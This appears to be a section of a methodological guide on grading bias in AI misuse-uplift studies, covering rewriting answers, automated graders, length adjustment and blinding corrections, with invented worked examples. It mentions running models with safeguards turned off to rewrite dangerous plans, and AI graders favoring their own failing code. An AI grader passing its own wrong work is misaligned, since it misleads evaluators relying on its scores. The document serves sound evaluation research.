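Automated similarity scores won't catch most of this. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers in several styles while keeping the scientific content the same. One version was deliberately unsure, with 13.6 hedging words per 1,000 compared with 1.5 in the originals, but its average similarity to the originals was still 0.998 out of 1. A score that barely changes with nine times as much hedging is unlikely to change with one wrong temperature. A second automated measure, designed to test factual consistency, fell to 0.895, but it is an average over a whole paper and doesn't show which sentence to check.

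### One passage before and after

An invented passage from a control-arm yeast plan shows what a human checker has to do. The participant wrote:

*5 g yeast, 10 g sugar, 200 ml water per bottle. Balloon on straight away. Water bath at 30, go to 35 if nothing after 20 min. Shake before each reading. Measure round balloon every 10 min for 1 hr.*

The rewriting model returned:

*Add 5 g of yeast and 10 g of sugar to 200 ml of water in each bottle, then attach a balloon. Place the bottles in a water bath at 30–35 °C. Measure the circumference of each balloon every 10 minutes for one hour.*

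The second version reads better, and a quick comparison might find nothing wrong with it. A checker who goes through it detail by detail would find four problems:

| What to compare | Original | Rewritten | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts | 5 g, 10 g, 200 ml | The same | Keep |
| Wording of the measurement | "Measure round balloon" | "Measure the circumference" | Keep: same meaning |
| Timing of readings | Every 10 minutes for 1 hour | The same | Keep |
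| Timing of the balloon | "Straight away" | Missing | Restore: gas escapes during a delay |
| Temperature | 30, then 35 if nothing happens | Anywhere from 30 to 35 | Restore: a condition became a range |
| Unit of temperature | None | °C | Remove if the rubric gives credit for units |
| Shaking | Before each reading | Missing | Restore |

If the rubric gave one point each for attaching the balloon at once, shaking the bottles and specifying the temperature, the rewriting would have lowered this participant's score by up to three points. The original plan may also have a flaw, since raising the temperature halfway through makes the bottles hard to compare. If so, the checker has to make sure the rewrite keeps that flaw along with the rest of the plan.

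A program can do some of this work by flagging every number or unit that differs between the two versions. A person then checks the steps, their order, the conditions, the reasons and the expressions of doubt. At 20 minutes per answer, checking 80 answers would take one person about 27 hours, which is small compared with the time participants spend writing them.

Some rewriting mistakes will reach the graders, who should therefore have a way to check suspicious details, for instance by asking a coordinator whether the original answer really has 80 °C. The coordinator can look it up and answer only that question, so the grader never sees the original's style.

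Finally, researchers should repeat the arm-guess test on the rewritten answers, using the same questions as before so that they can compare the two belief gaps. If the gap fell from 0.475 to 0.10, for example, rewriting would have removed most of the cues readers were using to guess the arm.

### Ideas can reveal the model after the words have changed

The new gap may stay well above zero even if the rewriting is perfect. Rajendhran and colleagues trained a detector, IdeaLens, to judge a document's ideas from a short outline. These outlines keep little of a human author's style. Pangram, a detector that judges wording, classified only 8.5% of the outline text from human documents as human-written. Yet IdeaLens separated human documents from AI ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.993.

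Shuffling the points in each outline did not change that AUC. When the researchers replaced each point with a label for its function, such as "evaluation", the AUC fell to 0.601. A template that puts every answer in the same order would therefore have reduced this detector's performance very little.

The researchers also tested documents whose words and ideas came from different sources. When a model had polished or paraphrased human writing, IdeaLens still classified 94.7% of the documents as human. It flagged 68% of the stories that people had written from AI outlines, most of which Pangram had missed. In many of the stories that IdeaLens missed, the writers had added events or settings. Participants who adapt a model's plan to their own laboratory might be similarly hard to identify.

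A human grader is unlikely to do as well as IdeaLens, which learned from about 842,000 documents. Those documents also covered many subjects, so their writers had far more freedom than participants who all answer the same question. But an expert could notice some of the same signs. According to Rajendhran and colleagues, AI ideas often contain details that would fit any similar subject, or instructions that sound specific but nobody could follow. For example, an AI-assisted yeast plan might recommend "appropriate measures to ensure an airtight seal", while someone who had done the experiment might write "tape the balloon on, it slips off when wet".

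Researchers shouldn't try to hide differences like these, because they are part of what the study is meant to measure. Normalization can remove cues unrelated to quality, but a grader may still guess the arm from the substance of the plan, and that guess may affect the score.

### Rewriting dangerous answers

In misuse studies, commercial models may also refuse to rewrite a plan for causing harm. They are probably most likely to refuse the most complete plans, and if AI access gave real uplift, most of those will be in the AI arm. Leaving out the refused plans would then make the uplift look smaller. Grading them in their original form would make them stand out among the rewritten ones.

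A partial refusal is worse than a full one because it is easier to miss. The model may return a document that looks complete but has a general phrase in place of a dangerous detail. The grader would then take points off for vagueness, although the participant had been specific. Comparing each rewritten answer with its original is the only dependable way to catch this.

Security rules may also forbid sending the answers to an outside company. An AI developer can run its own model internally with the safeguards turned off, much as OpenAI gave its expert participants a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse. Other researchers could use an open model on a computer with no network connection. Open models do not necessarily rewrite less faithfully. In Belem and colleagues' test with scientific findings, the small open model Qwen3 8B changed the certainty of 43% of sentences, while a Gemini 3.1 model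 changed 60%. The larger open model Llama 3.3 70B changed 64%, so it is worth testing several models on harmless protocols first.

A human editor with the right clearance is another option. The same person should edit every plan, in random order, because two editors would have two styles. At two hours per plan, 60 plans would take 120 hours. Any rewriting creates a second copy of each dangerous plan, possibly clearer than the first, and the researchers have to protect both.

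These obstacles will rule out full rewriting for some studies. Even the most restricted study can still use a template, a generous word limit and an automatic clean-up, because none of these requires a model to read the answers.

### Grading the same answers in both forms

Researchers can measure how much style affects scores by having graders score some answers in both original and rewritten forms. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used a similar design with automated reviewers, which scored different versions of the same paper one at a time. They consistently scored the confident version higher than the hesitant one. Score differences between versions associated with native and non-native English were much smaller and varied by model.

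In an uplift study, researchers would pick answers at random from both arms, and no grader would see the same answer twice. Each grader would get a similar mix of arms and forms, so that a harsh grader lowers all four averages about equally. The results might look like this, with scores out of 20:

| Form of the answers | AI arm | Control arm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
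| Rewritten | 12.2 | 9.6 | 2.6 |

In this invented example, rewriting the answers reduced the measured uplift by 1.4 points. If the rewriting didn't change the content, the drop is the combined effect of style and graders' beliefs about which answers had AI help.

The arm guesses can be used to roughly separate the effect of belief from the direct effect of style. Suppose the belief gap was 0.475 for the original answers and 0.10 for the rewritten ones, and that believing an answer had AI help adds one point out of 20 (equivalent to the half point out of ten assumed earlier). The narrower gap would then explain 0.375 × 1, or about 0.4 points, of the fall in uplift, and the direct effect of style would explain the remaining point. If believing in AI help instead took a point off, the narrower gap would have raised the uplift by about 0.4 points, so the direct effect of style would have to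 be about 1.8 points.

This comparison needs a lot of grading. Suppose researchers use 20 answers from each arm, with one grader per form, and graders' scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of two points. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.4-point difference would then extend about 1.75 points either way, so it would include zero. With three graders per form, it would extend about one point either way, but that takes 240 gradings. Even then, the study could detect a large effect of style but not a bias of 0.4 points.

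The control arm's average rose by 0.6 points after rewriting, which could mean that graders had been underrating terse answers or that the rewriting model had repaired some of the participants' mistakes. Researchers can look for such repairs by asking an expert to check the control answers whose scores rose most for improvements that the first checker missed. Until then, they should publish both uplift estimates, 4.0 and 2.6, and treat neither as the corrected one.

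## What can a study do when answers cannot be disguised?

Some answers are too dangerous to rewrite, and even a faithful rewrite can leave ideas that an expert associates with a chatbot. Researchers can avoid written answers, have a program grade them, or keep the graders' scores and account for grader bias in the analysis. Avoiding written answers removes the most bias, but it costs the most and changes what the study measures.

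### Outcomes that contain no writing

Hong and colleagues had their 153 novices do the laboratory work itself. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to find their own procedures and choose their own materials. Each task had a preset criterion for success, such as a minimum share of living cells in a sample. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that blinded scientists judged whether participants' biological outputs met these criteria.

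A scientist's opinion of chatbots can hardly affect a machine's count of living cells. The researchers still had to make some judgments, and they lowered the threshold for one task after the trial had ended. But they did this before they learned who was in which arm, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favor the model.

The table shows how many people in each arm succeeded. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that cannot reproduce on its own.

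| Task | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four of the 77 people in the AI arm and five of the 76 in the control arm completed all three core tasks. With so few successes, the result is consistent with a success rate in the AI arm anywhere from about a quarter of the control arm's to 2.6 times as high. One more success in the AI arm would have made the two rates almost equal.

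Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They learned more from partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more people reached the step in the AI arm than in the other arm. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). An uplift study that doesn't grade prose should record steps like these from the start, because relying on a single pass-or-fail result can remove a small bias but add a lot of random error.

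The trial also took a lot of time. Each participant had up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory, about ten times the 16 hours that Anthropic allowed for a written protocol. The trial produced results on only five tasks, all safe stand-ins for more dangerous work. Hong and colleagues also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they divided the work into separate tasks. The trial therefore could not show whether a participant could plan a whole project, which graders of written plans try to judge.

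On the other hand, a written plan can score well and still fail in the laboratory. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques that are hard to describe in writing. For questions about what people can physically do, laboratory results are better evidence than an expert's opinion of a document, even if the expert is fully blinded.

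Closed questions avoid prose with much less work, and a computer scored most of Zhang and colleagues' tasks for that reason. But planning is hard to test with them. In the yeast experiment described earlier, participants asked "Which bottles show how much the air expands?" would learn that they need such bottles. A blank form with 20 rows, one for each possible bottle, would reveal less. Participants would enter the contents and temperature of each bottle, and a program could check whether any of them lacked yeast. The form hides the writer's style, but it also leaves out reasons, doubts and backup plans, and the program will mark down a workable design that nobody anticipated.

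Researchers can sometimes measure planning by what people do, without having anyone read an essay. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study had to request materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. In the DNA task, people with models made their first requests sooner but chose the correct materials about as often as people without models.

### Automated graders are not blind

If a study needs written answers, a language model can score them against the rubric. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe an automated grader that RAND built for laboratory protocols. The grader matched human experts in preliminary tests, although Persaud, Lee and colleagues called for a more rigorous study of its accuracy. The protocols came from language models, so the tests could not show whether the grader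 treats human and AI writing alike.

A later RAND report, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), compared five grading methods on four sets of expert-graded answers, two of them in biology. A single rubric worked best and cut the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline automated graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did worse. In several cases the single-rubric method was at least as accurate as a small group of nonexperts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. But misuse studies use expert graders, and Dev and colleagues advise developers to check automated graders against experts before using them.

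A small average error can also hide a large bias. Suppose an automated grader using a 20-point rubric scores every AI-arm answer one point too high and every control answer one point too low. Its average absolute error is one point, or 5% of the scale, but it overstates uplift by two points.

Automated graders seem to make errors of this kind. Liu and colleagues' AI reviewers scored AI proposals almost a point higher than human ones, although human experts saw no difference. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports the same pattern for feedback on students' work. Compared with human experts, the automated graders scored model-written feedback higher and teaching assistants' feedback lower. Both errors would make uplift look larger.

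Graders respond to the text itself, so removing labels doesn't solve this. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong preference for AI-written stories even though the grader saw only the stories. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav (2026) tested the effect of style by adding grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing to students' answers without changing whether they were correct. Two models gave the altered essays lower scores despite instructions not to. A control participant who writes in hurried notes could lose points in the same way.

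Length only partly explains the preference. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that automated reviewers favored AI-written papers that were shorter than the human ones, and that human papers scored higher after a model had polished them. But length can matter a great deal. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers still got high scores when paired with unrelated questions.

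Ansari and colleagues tested whether models also favor their own answers. Eight models each answered 620 questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. To separate favoritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favored their own answers, ranking them 1.22 positions higher on average than the other models did. Telling the models who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect.

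Choosing a grader that participants didn't use may not be enough. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which reexamines data from an earlier experiment, found that models shared a preference for AI writing and detected no extra preference for their own. Both results could fit a finding by Wataoka and colleagues, whose work Ansari and colleagues cite, that automated graders scored text more generously than people did when the text was predictable to the grading model. A model's own writing should be especially predictable to it, and other models' writing may be more predictable than a novice's notes. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) therefore records how predictable each answer is to the grading model, which an uplift study could do too.

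A stricter rubric does not fully solve the problem, because automated graders can still favor their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested graders on yes-or-no items that a program could verify, such as whether a piece of code passed a particular test. GPT-5 was the most accurate of 12 automated graders on the coding items, and 97% of its verdicts were correct. But it was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from an unrelated model. Combining several graders reduced the bias but did not remove it. In an uplift study, a participant might copy a wrong step from a model, and the same model might then accept that step when grading.

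Labels can affect automated graders too. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) found that models rated literary passages less favorably when they were labeled AI-generated, and that models showed this bias more strongly than people did. So an automated grader might reward an answer for sounding like a chatbot but penalize it for containing the words "ChatGPT suggested this".

### What an automated grader would have to show

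Before an automated grader can replace human experts in an uplift study, researchers need to show that its errors are about the same in both arms. A grader that scores too generously is acceptable if it does so equally in both arms.

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human grades for documents from a field experiment with 388 employees of a clothing retailer. GPT-4o-mini graded the documents, and trained people graded a sample without knowing which arm each document came from. GPT-4o-mini's scores averaged 4.9 points higher than the human scores on scales of 20 and 22 points, but the gap was similar in both arms, so most of the leniency would cancel out in a comparison between them. However, everyone in this experiment had an AI tool, so it is unclear whether the errors would also cancel if one arm had no AI.

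Farach and colleagues also had a larger model, GPT-4o, regrade some documents. Its scores correlated at 0.92 with those of GPT-4o-mini, and the two differed by about a third of a point on average, but people scored the documents almost five points lower. Agreement among models shows that their scores are consistent, but they can all be wrong in the same way. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) makes the same point about a panel of four automated judges, all more lenient than the stricter of the clinicians who graded the same answers.

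Researchers should also check the automated grader on each rubric item separately. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends this for medical evaluations, citing a comparison in which the best of five automated judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria. An automated grader may reliably judge whether a plan names a temperature but not whether the plan would work.

The check needs many expert scores. If the difference between the automated score and the expert score has a standard deviation of two points, estimating the difference in errors between arms to within half a point takes about 120 answers from each arm. Few uplift studies have that many participants. A developer could combine several trials, but it would have to repeat the check when the task, the rubric or the models changed.

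A study can also combine automated and expert scores. Suppose an automated grader scores every answer and finds an uplift of 3.0 points. Experts then grade a random sample from each arm, and the automated scores average 1.2 points higher than the experts' scores in the AI arm and 0.3 points higher in the control arm. Subtracting the 0.9-point difference gives an uplift of 2.1 points. This corrects the automated grader's bias toward AI writing but keeps any bias the experts have.

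Automated graders have one advantage for studying bias. A person cannot forget an answer after scoring it, but researchers can give a model the same answer hundreds of times in separate conversations, sometimes with a note that the participant had AI help and sometimes without. The change in score is a direct and inexpensive measure of the model's belief effect, but it is not evidence about the belief effect in human graders.

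### Adjusting for length

Researchers who keep human scores can try to remove the effect of style statistically. Length is an obvious feature to adjust for, because a program can count words. The usual method adds word count to the statistical model, which in effect compares AI-arm answers with control answers of the same length.

Farach and colleagues' field experiment shows how much answer length can matter. Pairs of employees wrote a one-page plan for using AI in their department. All the pairs could use Microsoft's Copilot, but half had to discuss the task first and then have Copilot draft the plan from a transcript. Their plans scored 4.96 points lower out of 22 than the other pairs' plans. They were also shorter, averaging 454 words compared with 740, and word count had a correlation of 0.65 with the automated grader's score. Adjusting for length reduced the gap to 3.34 points.

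Farach and colleagues then calculated how important unmeasured differences would have to be, relative to word count, to explain the rest of the effect. The answer depends on how much of the variation in scores a complete set of factors could explain, which cannot be determined from the data. If it could explain only 30% more than their model did, the unmeasured differences would have to be 3.67 times as important as word count, which seems unlikely. If it could explain all the variation, they would need to be only 0.65 times as important.

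Adjusting for length has a more basic problem in an uplift study, because length is partly a result of AI help. Suppose AI-arm plans for the yeast experiment average 150 words more than control plans. Fifty of these words describe two extra correct steps, worth a point each, and the other 100 are padding that earns no points. The graders are unbiased, so the measured uplift of two points is correct. But within each arm, plans differ in length mainly because some contain more steps, and scores rise by about one point for every 25 extra words. The adjustment therefore subtracts six points for the extra 150 words, giving an uplift of minus four points.

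Matching answers by length also compares different kinds of people. A 400-word plan may be typical of the AI arm, whereas someone who writes 400 words without a model may be unusually knowledgeable or careful. Random assignment made the arms alike on average, but not the subsets of each arm who write 400-word plans. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment and What to Do about It*, warn that social scientists often distort experiments this way, by controlling for a variable the treatment could have changed or by dropping or grouping participants according to it.

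A study can safely adjust for something measured before random assignment. For example, every participant could write a short practice answer first, and the analysis could adjust for its length. This makes the estimate more precise by accounting for natural wordiness, but it cannot remove wordiness that the model caused.

To correct for padding, researchers need to know how much graders reward it. They could add 100 words of harmless filler to some control answers and see how the scores change. If the filler raises scores by 0.3 points, and an expert estimates that AI-arm answers contain about 100 words of padding, the correction is 0.3 points instead of six.

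### Corrections based on graders' guesses

Other methods use graders' guesses about the arm. *Assessing Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Arandjelović, 2012) proposed comparing treated and untreated patients who made the same guess about their treatment. Patients who think they got the drug should have similar expectations whether or not they are right, so any remaining difference between them should come from the drug. The method makes this comparison for each possible guess and then combines the results. In a simulated trial with a true effect of 0.1, it gave 0.107, while subtracting the untreated group's average from the treated group's gave 0.141.

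An uplift study could do the same with graders' guesses. In the earlier worked example, the study would compare 28 AI-arm answers with 8 control answers among those graders took for AI-assisted, 6 with 24 among those they attributed to the control arm, and 6 with 8 among those they were unsure about. Because these groups are uneven, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 29 answers per arm instead of 40. If graders guess very well, some groups may be empty.

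In *The difference between ‘placebo group’ and ‘placebo control’*, Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues (2023) give more weight to incorrect guesses. They divide participants into four groups by treatment and guess, then draw simulated scores from each group so that half come from people who guessed correctly and half from people who guessed wrongly. This is meant to resemble a trial with perfect blinding. Repeating the calculation for other proportions gives a "correct guess rate curve", which shows how the estimated effect changes as blinding gets worse.

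In simulations where patients' expectations raised their scores and the drug itself had no effect, ordinary analysis wrongly found an effect in 78% of trials, compared with 3% for the new method. Szigeti and colleagues also reanalyzed a trial of psychedelic microdosing, the practice of taking very small doses of drugs such as LSD. In that trial, 72% of guesses about treatment were correct. Five outcomes showed significant benefits before the adjustment. Only one, how energetic people felt, remained significant afterward, and that effect was about 40% smaller.

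Applied to graders, the method would rely heavily on a few answers. In the worked example, graders guessed correctly for 52 answers and wrongly for 14. Each wrongly guessed answer would count nearly four times as much as each correctly guessed one, so one or two unusual scores could change the result.

Both methods can also fail badly if graders guess from quality. The table adds average scores to the earlier example in which graders guess "AI" for every plan they scored at 12 or more out of 20, and it assumes that they have no belief effect:

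| Graders' guess | AI arm | Control arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arm | 28 plans, average 15.0 | 10 plans, average 14.5 | 0.5 |
| Control arm | 12 plans, average 9.0 | 30 plans, average 8.5 | 0.5 |
| All plans | 40 plans, average 13.2 | 40 plans, average 10.0 | 3.2 |

The true uplift is 3.2 points, because nothing has biased the scores. Comparing plans that received the same guess from graders lowers the estimate to 0.5, and reweighting the guesses gives almost the same answer, so both methods remove most of the real uplift. Szigeti and colleagues acknowledge that their method can hide real benefits if patients guess correctly because they feel better, so they looked at what participants had based their guesses on. In the microdosing trial, 55% mainly cited bodily or perceptual sensations and 23% cited mental benefits. Uplift studies could use graders' reasons for their guesses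 in the same way.

When graders guess purely from style, comparing answers that received the same guess would probably understate uplift. Control answers that graders mistake for AI-assisted work may come from the best writers in that arm, who may also know more science. AI-arm answers that seem unassisted may come from people who barely used the model.

*Distinguishing immunological and behavioral effects of vaccination* (2023) describes the same problem in vaccine trials. People may infer from a side effect that they got the vaccine, and unmeasured traits may affect both who gets the side effect and who gets ill. Knowing people's beliefs is then not enough to separate the vaccine's direct effect from the effect of believing they got it. In an uplift study, the style cue corresponds to the side effect, and the participant's skill to the unmeasured trait.

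These corrections are therefore best used as secondary analyses in large studies where graders mostly cite style as the reason for their guesses. Szigeti and colleagues recommend that researchers first run simulations with numbers like their own, because the method becomes less reliable with small samples, small effects and very accurate guesses. Most misuse trials have small samples, and graders may also guess accurately in trials that use open-ended plans.

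### Reporting a range

A study can also leave its estimate unadjusted and report how much bias it would take to change the conclusion. Farach and colleagues did this for a different flaw in their experiment, where one arm worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon. They calculated that tiredness would have to lower scores by 0.81 standard deviations to explain their result, while the largest time-of-day effects in earlier research were 0.2 to 0.3.

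For bias from graders' suspicions, the calculation uses the formula given earlier, in which the bias equals the belief effect multiplied by the belief gap. Imagine a study that measures an uplift of 0.9 points on a ten-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 1.5, and a belief gap of 0.475. Subtracting the bias for a range of belief effects gives:

| Assumed belief effect | Uplift without the bias | 95% confidence interval |
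|---|---|---|
| −1 point | 1.38 | 0.78 to 1.98 |
| −0.5 points | 1.14 | 0.54 to 1.74 |
| None | 0.90 | 0.30 to 1.50 |
| +0.5 points | 0.66 | 0.06 to 1.26 |
| +1 point | 0.43 | −0.18 to 1.03 |

For bias to explain the whole uplift, graders would have to add 1.9 points to every answer they were sure had AI help. Adding just over 0.6 points would make the confidence interval include zero. The evidence for uplift is weak if a bias of that size is plausible and holds otherwise, which readers can judge for themselves.

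The range should be wider if the belief gap is uncertain, as it will be with only a few graders. A study that never asked graders to guess the arm can use a gap of 1, the value for graders who know the arm. Published studies could add this calculation without regrading any answers. The range covers only the belief effect, so any correction for padding or other direct effects of style must be added separately.

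The belief effect may also differ between the arms. If it can range from −0.5 to +0.5 points in each arm separately, and graders' average beliefs are 0.775 and 0.30 as in the worked example, the bias could reach 0.54 points in either direction instead of 0.24. That extreme requires graders to penalize suspected AI help in one arm and reward it in the other, which seems unlikely. If graders only penalize it, the measured uplift could be too low by up to 0.39 points.

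Assumptions about how graders react to suspected AI help can decide whether a model counts as dangerous. The upper end of the confidence interval for uplift would be 1.89 points if graders only penalize suspected AI help, and 2.04 if they might react in opposite ways in the two arms. If a developer had set its limit at 2 points, only the second value would exceed it. Researchers should choose the range of grader reactions to allow for before they see any scores, preferably from an experiment in which graders score identical answers with and without being told that a model helped.
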